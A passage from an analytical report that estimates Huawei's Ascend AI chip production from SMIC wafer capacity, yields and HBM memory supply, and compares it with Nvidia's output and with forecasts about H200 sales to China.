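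| Who gave the figure | Year | Published figure | What it counts | Logic dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 2025 | at most 200,000 | chips China could make | up to 0.4 million |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | up to 1 million | dies, including stock | up to 1 million |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 700,000 | chips, half of them 910Cs | 1.05 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | finished chips | 1.46 million |
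| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | chips sold | 1 to 2 million |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | up to 1.6 million | dies, including stock | up to 1.6 million |
| Wall Street Journal | 2026 | 1.5 million | chips Huawei expected to ship | 3 million |
| White House officials | 2026 | "a few million" | 910Cs Huawei could make | 6 million for 3 million chips |

News reports from the second half of 2026 confirm a shortage but give little information about production volume. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that buyers could no longer get the chip. In September, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

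The available plans for 2027 are mostly launch dates. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. On volume, Nvidia predicted that SMIC would be making several million of the old 910Bs by 2027. McGuire has used a figure of 4 million Huawei chips for that year, but only to argue that Nvidia's lead would grow even at that volume.

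### From wafer to finished chip

The factory method multiplies a series of quantities:

finished chips per month = wafer starts per month × candidate dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

A candidate die is a complete die that fits on the wafer, whether or not it works. Standard wafers are 300 millimetres across, and some area at the round edge goes to waste. A common approximation gives about 80 candidate dies per wafer for the 910C, at 665 square millimetres per die, and about 143 for the 950, at 400 square millimetres.

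Die yield depends strongly on size. Tiny defects land on the wafer during production, and in the simplest model a single defect ruins a die. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that escape is:

die yield = exp(−area × defect density)

As an illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of dies work for the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. That implies a defect density of about one per 384 square millimetres. The average 910C die would then have 1.7 defects and the average 950 die about one.

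| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die (mm²) | 665 | 400 |
| Candidate dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Finished chips per wafer, at 80% packaging yield | 5.7 | 20 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 4.3–4.5 | 10.2 |

A wafer of 950s thus provides about 2.3 times as much compute as a wafer of 910Cs, even though each 950 is slower. Almost all of the gain comes from yield, because the share of dies that work is twice as large for the 950. The two chips have similar performance per square millimetre, and the 950's smaller dies fill only slightly more of the wafer.

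The comparison assumes that both chips have the same defect density, which may overstate the 950's advantage. SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, a newer version of its 7-nanometre-class process, and new processes usually have more defects. The 950 would lose its advantage if N+3 had about 1.8 times the defect density of the process used for the 910C.

The formula also somewhat underestimates the yield of large dies, because defects tend to cluster, so several can hit the same die and leave others clean. A common alternative, yield = (1 + area × defect density ÷ 3)^−3, gives 24% for the 910C's die and 39% for the 950's from the same 70% starting point. The 950's advantage per wafer then falls to about 1.9 times. Manufacturers can also switch off a faulty section of a die and sell the chip at a lower speed. Huawei may do this, since published ratings for versions of the 910B range from 280 to 400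 TFLOPS.

Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes around eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. This is probably partly because SMIC lacks extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines and has to print the finest patterns in several passes. At eight months, the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026. Multiplying SMIC's monthly capacity at the end of 2026 by twelve would therefore overestimate Huawei's output for the year. Epoch AI uses a lag of five months in its model.

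### Whether SMIC has enough wafers

Based on the figures above, a million 950s a year would take about 4,100 wafers a month, or 4,700 if only 70% of packages worked. Patel and colleagues estimate SMIC's total capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call this conservative. The million 950s would need less than a tenth of that capacity. A million 910Cs a year would need about 14,700 wafers a month.

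Patel and colleagues similarly conclude that at most 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for large-scale Ascend production. They write that this would yield millions of dies per month, which must be a slip, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size. 3dtested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, puts the output at several million chips a year.

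Reported yields are vague. Bloomberg's sources cited "underwhelming" production yields as a reason Chinese companies could not realistically triple their total chip output in 2026, but gave no figure for Huawei. The 3dtested article cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would get over 5 million 910B dies in the fourth quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave Ascend half its output, even with a yield below 50%. Half of 60,000 wafers a month would supply 7.2 million candidate dies in a quarter, so 5 million good ones would require a yield of 69%. If the 5 million is a yearly rate, the yield is 17%, nearly the same as Epoch AI's example implies for that die. The yearly reading seems more likely, although the match could be a coincidence.

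Small changes in SMIC's defect density have a large effect on the number of wafers Huawei needs, especially for the 910C:

| Assumed yield of the 137 mm² phone die | 950 die yield | Wafers a month for a million 950s a year | 910C die yield | Wafers a month for a million 910Cs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 11,000 | 3% | 75,000 |
| 70% | 35% | 4,100 | 18% | 14,700 |
| 85% | 62% | 2,300 | 45% | 5,700 |

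Other products compete for the same wafers. Huawei needed tens of millions of Kirin phone chips a year in 2024, according to Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024). Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) puts the total since 2023 at more than 100 million devices. Making roughly 33 million a year would take about 8,600 wafers a month at a 70% yield, twice as many as a million 950s would need. Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly low share of its capacity because phone chips, whose small dies yield much better, were the better business.

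Cambricon also relies on SMIC. 3dtested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* reports that the company was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and competes with Huawei for some of the same wafers. If each Cambricon chip used one die of the 910C's size, meeting that target would take about 3,700 wafers a month. Several other Chinese companies design AI chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Alibaba's chip unit had sold 470,000 chips and Baidu's 200,000, though not all of these designs need SMIC.

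Epoch AI's 2026 mix of 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs would take about 10,700 wafers a month if SMIC made every die. Adding the Kirin and Cambricon chips brings the total to about 23,000, roughly half of SemiAnalysis's capacity figure for the end of 2025. If the phone die yielded only 50%, the same products would need about 75,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. Most of the increase would come from the large 910C and Cambricon dies. However, Huawei does not have to make all of the 910C dies new. Patel and colleagues thought the 2025 logic supply could have supported 1.175 million Ascends, about 370,000 more than they expected Huawei to finish.

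SMIC's capacity is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims for a fivefold increase over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres. This implies a starting point of 20,000, less than half SemiAnalysis's figure of 45,000. At 20,000, phone and AI chips together would already exceed SMIC's capacity, and Huawei would have to choose between them. Huawei is adding two factories of its own, which could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines.

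Logic dies are probably not the tightest limit on 950 production in 2026, because the chip needs so few wafers that Huawei could give it priority over phones. This is less certain for the 910C, because its large dies become very expensive to make if SMIC's yields are poor.

### Packaging

Working dies must still be packaged into finished chips. China has a large packaging industry, and Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as firms that developed their skills over decades of work for foreign chip companies. Epoch AI does not say how many Ascends each firm assembles. AI chips are harder to package than most of what these firms have handled, because each logic die and HBM stack needs thousands of tiny connections to the interposer.

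The 80% packaging yield in the calculations above is Epoch AI's assumption. No measured yield for the Ascend has been published, but some evidence suggests that packaging has limited Huawei's output. Bloomberg's sources, in the report that Gulf News carried, said that the difficulty of joining two dies in the 910C partly explained a persistent shortage, which let Cambricon win customers. They also said that Huawei's output had improved meaningfully over the summer of 2025.

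A packaging failure wastes more than a bad logic die does. The manufacturer can test logic dies before assembly and throw away the faulty ones, losing only some silicon. Once the parts are bonded, the manufacturer usually can't recover the good ones from a failed package. A 910C has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. At an 80% packaging yield, Huawei has to start 125 packages to finish 100 chips, and the 25 failures waste 50 good logic dies and 200 HBM stacks.

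High packaging yields are hard to achieve because each added part is another chance for the package to fail. If a 910C works only when all ten parts bond correctly, each bond must succeed about 97.8% of the time to reach 80% overall. The 96 GB version of the 950DT has only four HBM stacks, so it should be easier to assemble, and each failure would waste less memory.

If packaging yield fell from 80% to 60%, making a million 950s would take about 5,500 wafers a month instead of 4,100, and SMIC could probably supply the extra wafers. But each finished 910C would use up more than 13 HBM stacks instead of ten, and Huawei has far more trouble replacing HBM stacks than wafers. The 950PR may avoid much of this loss, since it probably doesn't use HBM.

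## Huawei's output estimated from memory supply

Analysts also estimate Huawei's output by adding up the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can obtain and dividing by the amount each chip needs. Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate of 1.5 million chips this way. Analysts use this method because Huawei could respond to a shortage of logic dies by asking SMIC to make fewer phone chips and more Ascends, but it has no similar reserve of HBM. US rules have barred foreign suppliers from selling most HBM to China since the end of 2024, and Chinese manufacturers are only starting to make it.

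### Why HBM is hard to make

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches vertical holes through the silicon, fills them with copper and grinds the wafer down to about a twentieth of a millimetre. It then cuts out the dies and bonds them together in stacks of eight or twelve. Dies this thin crack and warp easily when heated, and one bad bond can ruin the whole stack.

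China's largest DRAM maker is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a study by SemiAnalysis, assume that 35% of the dies CXMT makes for its eight-layer HBM3 work, and that 70% of stacks survive assembly:

0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245

So about a quarter of the dies end up in a usable stack. The calculation applies the die yield once, rather than once per layer, because the manufacturer can discard faulty dies before assembly, as with logic dies. A 70% yield over eight layers means that each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

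CXMT also has a commercial reason to make little HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM very profitable. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's operating margin at about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. They found no mention of HBM in CXMT's listing prospectus. China's HBM shortage is therefore partly due to CXMT's choice of what to make, and the government could push it to make more HBM.

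### The argument that memory sets the limit

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough logic dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had the memory to finish. They thought foreign HBM would run out around the end of 2025 and that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 250,000 910Cs (their range goes up to 300,000). They concluded that, without more smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

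They also pointed to trade talks in which Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. This suggests that HBM is the tighter constraint, though Beijing may have asked for the concession it thought it could get.

Epoch AI agrees that memory is the limit, yet its estimate of Huawei's output rises from 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. The increase comes mainly from the 950PR, which probably doesn't use HBM and makes up half of the 2026 total. The other 750,000 chips do use HBM, slightly fewer than the 2025 total. By these estimates, SemiAnalysis was about right on HBM but did not foresee how many chips Huawei would build without it. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models.

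### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took full effect. Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of them directly to Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between the announcement of the controls on December 2, 2024 and the compliance deadline on December 31.

Epoch AI estimates what was left for 2026 by subtracting the memory in chips Huawei had already made. Each stack holds 16 GB, so a 910B with 64 GB needs four and a 910C with 128 GB needs eight. With an assumed packaging yield of 80%, the calculation runs as follows:

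- Huawei's share of the stockpile: 13 million × 80% = 10.4 million stacks
- Stacks in finished chips: 300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8 = 6.08 million
- Stacks used, including those lost in failed packages: 6.08 million ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million
- Stacks left: 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million
- 910Cs these can support: 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000

The result is the difference between two much larger numbers, so it is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stockpile. Each ten percentage points of the stockpile changes the result by 130,000 910Cs. In an earlier study of the CloudMatrix 384, SemiAnalysis credited Huawei with all 13 million stacks, which would leave enough for 540,000 910Cs. By September 2025 it was attributing the same number of stacks to China as a whole, which makes 80% a reasonable guess for Huawei's share.

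Epoch AI subtracts only production from late 2024 onwards, which leaves out the chips Huawei made earlier that year. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends for the whole of 2024, most of them 910Bs. If the memory for all of those came from the 13 million stacks, Huawei would have about 600,000 stacks left after the production they count for 2024 and 2025, enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. This may be why they expected the stockpile to run out a year earlier. Seven million of the stacks arrived too late to go into chips finished in 2024, but the other 6 million would have been more than enough for that year's production.

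The 910C had sold out in China by August 2026. This is consistent with a nearly empty stockpile, but it doesn't show how many chips the stockpile supported.

### Smuggled memory

The smuggling estimate is the weakest part of the model, and Epoch AI calls it speculative. It relies on the monthly revenue published by CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly sold restricted HBM into China. Epoch AI treats any revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled HBM, converts it to gigabytes at $15 each and assigns 80% to Huawei.

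For 2025, this gives enough memory to save part of the stockpile for 2026, which raises the number of 910Cs that year from 280,000 to 430,000. For 2026, it gives enough memory for 80,000 950DTs.

Smuggling enough memory for these chips would involve little money. The 80,000 950DTs carry 96 GB each, or 7.7 million GB. Allowing for packaging losses and the 20% that goes to other companies, smugglers would have to bring in 12 million GB, which is $180 million of extra revenue at $15 per GB. For the 150,000 910Cs, the extra revenue would be about $450 million.

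Rising memory prices could give a distributor that much extra revenue without any smuggling, even if it sold no more ordinary memory than before. According to Wang and colleagues, CXMT's average selling price rose by 63%, 68% and 57% in three successive quarters up to March 2026, more than quadrupling. Unless the baseline allows for these increases, the method will overestimate smuggling in 2026.

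The method could also miss most of the trade. Patel and colleagues believed that the CoAsia and Faraday route had closed by September 2025, after they exposed it, but warned that there could be others. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on one such route. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but the restrictions on a finished package depend on its processor. One smuggler therefore has packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and discard the processors. Many stacks crack or warp in the process, adding to the 20% loss Epoch AI allows for packaging.

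A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. An HBM3E stack usually holds 24 or 36 GB, so the new price is between $111 and $167 per GB. The old price was close to Epoch AI's $15 per GB, which looks fair for 2025 but far too low for late 2026. If the distributors had earned the broker's price on every sale, their extra revenue would correspond to memory for only 7,000 to 11,000 950DTs instead of 80,000. They probably earned much less than that price, and nobody has published reliable volumes.

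The same report contains better evidence of the shortage itself. Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Huawei would be unlikely to do this if it expected to have enough Chinese HBM in 2027.

### CXMT and XMC

For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT allocates to HBM each month. Wang and colleagues put the number at about 5,000 out of 265,000 at the end of 2025, and expect the HBM allocation to reach 100,000 by the end of 2028.

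Epoch AI treats these figures as the rate at the end of each year and assumes that five months pass between the start of a memory wafer and the finished Ascend. Chips completed in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was making much less HBM than it would by December. If production grows steadily between year-ends, the wafer path works out like this:

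| Year | HBM wafers a month at year-end | Wafers behind that year's chips | Huawei's assumed share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | about 106,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | about 385,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | about 726,000 | 65% |

At 30,000 wafers a month, production throughout 2026 would total 360,000 wafers, more than three times as many. Epoch AI reports that its two timing assumptions reduce its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output using Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

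The model also includes XMC, a smaller manufacturer in Wuhan. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Together the two companies supply enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs in 2026.

The estimated 240,000 chips would need 1.2 million memory stacks, at four per chip and allowing for packaging losses. CXMT would have to make about 1.4 million to supply its other customers too. That is about 13.3 good stacks per wafer. With eight dies per stack and SemiAnalysis's yield of 25%, each wafer would need room for about 425 dies, which is plausible for dies of just under 150 square millimetres. The estimate is therefore consistent with that yield, and it would rise or fall in proportion to the true yield.

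The stacks also have to suit the chip. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs of 2026 to have 96 GB of memory because that takes only eight-layer stacks. The full 144 GB would take twelve-layer stacks, which CXMT is less likely to manage. Each of the chip's four stacks has to deliver 1 TB/s, compared with 0.8 TB/s for each of the H200's six. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom design that is faster than the industry standard. In late November, TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reported that Huawei would disclose a design with twice the data-pin density of the Korean companies' current products. More pins allow more data through at the same speed per pin. But a chip built for custom stacks might not work with ordinary smuggled ones, which Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 extra 950DTs depends on.

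### Evidence on CXMT's progress in late 2026

News reports from 2026 suggest that 240,000 is too high. Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT's HBM3 had been delayed to the second half of the year. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and might skip that generation to focus on HBM3E. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had started making HBM3E in small quantities.

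The most detailed account is Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), published at the end of October. Two people familiar with the matter said CXMT's HBM3E had a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one of the sources said the company expected to begin limited production within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

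The yield Reuters reported may be good news for CXMT, since SemiAnalysis had assumed about 25% for HBM3 and expected HBM3E to be harder to make. But Reuters does not specify which steps its figure covers. If it counts only stacking losses, and CXMT also loses 65% of its dies before stacking, the overall yield would be around 9%.

The timing is a bigger problem for the estimate. With a five-month lag, HBM3E wafers started in November or December would not reach finished Ascends until spring 2027. Any Chinese HBM in the 950DTs of 2026 must come from earlier production, which seems to have been small. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

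Huawei may still have shipped a good number of 950DTs. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026), Huawei planned to install the chip in its own cloud in August instead of the fourth quarter. Huawei has not disclosed who makes the memory. If Chinese factories could not supply enough, the rest presumably came from foreign stacks, so Epoch AI's total for the 950DT could be close to correct even if its assumptions about the memory's sources are wrong.

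### Competition from other Chinese chipmakers

Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are also expanding production of AI chips and need the same memory. Epoch AI therefore assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% by 2028.

Even the 75% share assumed for Huawei in 2026 may be too high. It leaves about 350,000 of CXMT's stacks for all of Huawei's rivals, enough for 70,000 chips with four stacks each. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026. Either these companies have foreign memory, or they will miss their targets or bid for some of the memory that the model assigns to Huawei.

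China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar increases. Four memory stacks at the Shenzhen broker's price would cost $16,000, more than 40% of the price of Huawei's card.

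The new price also makes it harder to believe that Huawei is selling 320,000 950DTs in 2026. At $37,000 each, that many would bring in almost all of the $12 billion Huawei expects from AI processors this year. Even at about $25,000, the lowest price that the reported increases imply for July, they would bring in two-thirds. Huawei may be keeping many 950DTs for its own cloud, or making fewer than 320,000.

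### The slower memory of the 950PR

Half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate depend on its unconfirmed view that the 950PR does not use HBM. Huawei calls the chip's memory HiBL 1.0, but TrendForce noted in September that the company had not disclosed where or how it is made.

The quantities support Epoch AI's reading. The 750,000 950PRs carry 128 GB each, or 96 million GB in total. That is about four times the memory in the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can support. If the 950PR used Chinese HBM, China would have to be making several times as much HBM as anyone has reported, or Huawei would have to be making far fewer than 750,000 950PRs.

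Ordinary memory would be much easier for Huawei to obtain. It yields three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, so 750,000 chips would take up to 10,000 of CXMT's wafers a month, about 3% of its capacity. The chip's 1.6 TB/s bandwidth does not require HBM, because Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 matches it with graphics memory. Epoch AI also considers a custom CXMT design that falls between the two types.

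This substitution leaves the 950PR with half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Huawei therefore aims the chip at prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's input, because prefill depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed.

### From 1.5 million chips to 880,000 H100-equivalents

The table sorts Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by source of memory, using 0.505 H100-equivalents for each 950 and 0.79 for each 910C.

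| Source of memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 | 43% |
| Foreign stockpile | 910C | 280,000 | 221,000 | 25% |
| Stockpile spared by smuggling in 2025 | 910C | 150,000 | 119,000 | 13% |
| CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 | 14% |
| Smuggling in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 5% |
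| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** | **100%** |

Foreign HBM supports 43% of the compute, as much as the 950PR does. Most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up during 2026, so Huawei has to replace about 340,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 before its output can grow.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips worldwide in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 3.8% of that, or as much as 6% within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make 121,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's total. Nvidia's total would be nearly 200 times as large in that case because Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte.

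The 0.5% figure leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too, so it is not the most China could do without foreign parts. Adding those chips gives 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output.

These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales. Inside China, Huawei is ahead of Nvidia in 2026, because mainland companies had received at most about 90,000 H200s through licensed sales by November.

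### Output in 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if all its HBM were made in China. Its output would have grown about eightfold but would still be only around 1% of Nvidia's, which would be nearly 100 million.

Memory supply explains less of the gap by the end of those two years. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM shrinks from 73 times to 11 times as CXMT expands and its yield improves. Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, mainly because its chips improve faster than Huawei's. More memory would therefore help Huawei less in 2028 than it would today.

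Huawei's plans add to this effect. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will carry 288 GB of memory, three times as much as a 96 GB 950DT, for about twice the compute. Each gigabyte of scarce HBM will therefore support about a third less compute, though the larger memory and higher bandwidth are useful in other ways.

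Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei obtains ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted, it would cost about $300 billion or more.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is only a rough calculation. Epoch assumes that China will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year, well above the 1.4 million in some published estimates, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as in late 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

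The 2030 figure depends heavily on the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. Epoch AI assumes it has 384 GB of memory and eight times the speed of a 950, which works out to about 96 GB per H100-equivalent, compared with about 288 GB for the 960DT. This assumption raises the 2030 figure about threefold, and the rest of the increase comes from growth in memory supply after 2028.

### The case for a faster ramp

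Some published figures for CXMT are much higher. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026), a May article on a small hardware site, reports that CXMT is moving about 20% of its output to HBM3, with mass production due by the end of 2026. That is 60,000 wafers a month, twice SemiAnalysis's figure. Wccftech also reported a plan to devote much of CXMT's capacity to HBM3, and argued that success would let Huawei expand Ascend production. Its main concern was yield, because CXMT has no extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

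CXMT has the factories to do this. Patel and colleagues calculate that China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of its DRAM wafers, once CXMT converts its production lines. They call their forecast of 2 million stacks somewhat conservative. Wang and colleagues already include some government pressure in their path to 100,000 wafers and think it could intensify.

Other Chinese companies are also moving into HBM production. Tom's Hardware reported in January that three Chinese toolmakers were developing machines for assembling HBM, which would reduce the effect of export controls on equipment. YMTC, China's main maker of flash storage, plans to use half of a new plant for DRAM and to start assembling HBM, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. Epoch AI's projection to 2028 includes only CXMT and XMC. An analyst quoted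 by The Investor, a South Korean business site, called CXMT's HBM3E "a major step forward", although SK Hynix had begun mass production of the same generation two years earlier.

The argument is stronger for 2028 than for 2026. The wafers set aside for HBM will produce much less memory than planned if three-quarters of the dies are unusable, and the reports from October and November describe limited production, not the mass production that Borecraft expected. But CXMT has the wafers and the money, and Chinese chip designers will pay several times the normal price for HBM. Yields on a new product also tend to improve with practice.

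If CXMT put twice as many wafers into HBM as SemiAnalysis expects, at the same yield, Huawei could make about 2 million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028. That would be only 2% of Nvidia's worldwide output. The increase would be large compared with Nvidia's sales to China, though, because the extra million H100-equivalents would match the most that the ten buyers approved by Washington could have purchased in H200s.

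## The forecasts of December 2025 and how they have fared

The US government decided to allow H200 sales in December 2025, before most of the evidence on Huawei's 2026 output existed, so both sides relied on forecasts of how much compute Huawei could make and how much China would buy from Nvidia. IFP and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations published the two main quantitative forecasts that month, and both argued against large sales. White House officials, Nvidia and several banks expected higher output from Huawei or from Chinese chipmakers as a group.

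### McGuire's two cases for Huawei

McGuire made a median forecast and a high one. The median forecast starts from 400,000 chips in 2025, which McGuire took to be the top of the published range. The high forecast doubles every figure in the median one.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| in H100-equivalents | 0.30–0.32 million | 0.63–0.65 million | 1.0 million |
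| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| in H100-equivalents | 0.61–0.63 million | 1.27–1.30 million | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |

All the Huawei chips in the 2025 column are 910Cs. In 2026 half are 910Cs and half are 950s, and in 2027 all are 950s. Because the 950 is slower, Huawei's chip count grows 2.5 times in 2026 while its compute only doubles.

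For Nvidia, McGuire started from Jensen Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, and assumed 50% growth in each of the next two years. McGuire also assumed that each new Nvidia chip would make up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. Nvidia's best chip was expected to go from five times the TPP of Huawei's best to seventeen times by late 2027. So even in the high case, the forecast has Huawei's compute falling from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it falls from just under 3% to 1%.

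McGuire then supposed that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would be about 9% of the compute Nvidia made that year. China accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls, so three million was a plausible guess at Chinese demand.

McGuire concluded that with those sales, China would acquire more compute in 2026 than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The arithmetic supports this. Three million H200s would provide 4.6 to 4.7 times the compute of Huawei's 2026 output in the median case and 2.3 to 2.4 times in the high case. They would also exceed Huawei's 2027 output in both cases. To make 3 million H100-equivalents in 2028, Huawei would need about three million of its next chip, the 960, which is roughly twice as fast as the 950. That is fewer chips than it would make in 2027 in the high case, but 50%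 more than in the median case.

### IFP's nine scenarios

IFP asked how much more of the compute produced in 2026 would go to the United States than to China. It used the method from its October report, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which dealt with the B30A. Nvidia had planned this half-speed Blackwell chip for China, but Trump declined to approve it.

IFP expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, with a quarter going to partner countries. A B300-equivalent is the processing power of one B300, which IFP rates at 3.8 H100s by TPP, a little above the 3.4 that its own server specifications imply. IFP first estimated that Nvidia would produce 4.34 million, assuming that the world's stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3 times during the year. It then divided that figure by 63%, Nvidia's share of the TSMC packaging capacity that nearly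 all American AI chips use, to get the total.

For China, IFP averaged two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output, 62,000 B300-equivalents from SemiAnalysis and 160,000 from Bloomberg. It added half as much again for other Chinese designers, which gives 167,000. The whole model fits in one line, in millions of B300-equivalents:

US lead = 0.75 × (6.89 − chips diverted from other buyers) ÷ (0.167 + chips reaching China)

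If manufacturers can expand production to meet Chinese orders, they divert no chips from other buyers. If they cannot expand at all, every chip sent to China is one fewer for everyone else. IFP worked out four levels of Chinese purchases under both assumptions, plus one case in which China gets nothing, which makes nine scenarios:

| What China obtains | B300-equivalents | US lead if supply expands | US lead if it cannot |
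|---|---|---|---|
| No American chips | 0 | 31 times | 31 times |
| 4% of planned American output, smuggled | 0.28 million | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 million | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 million | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 45% of all planned American output | 3.10 million | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

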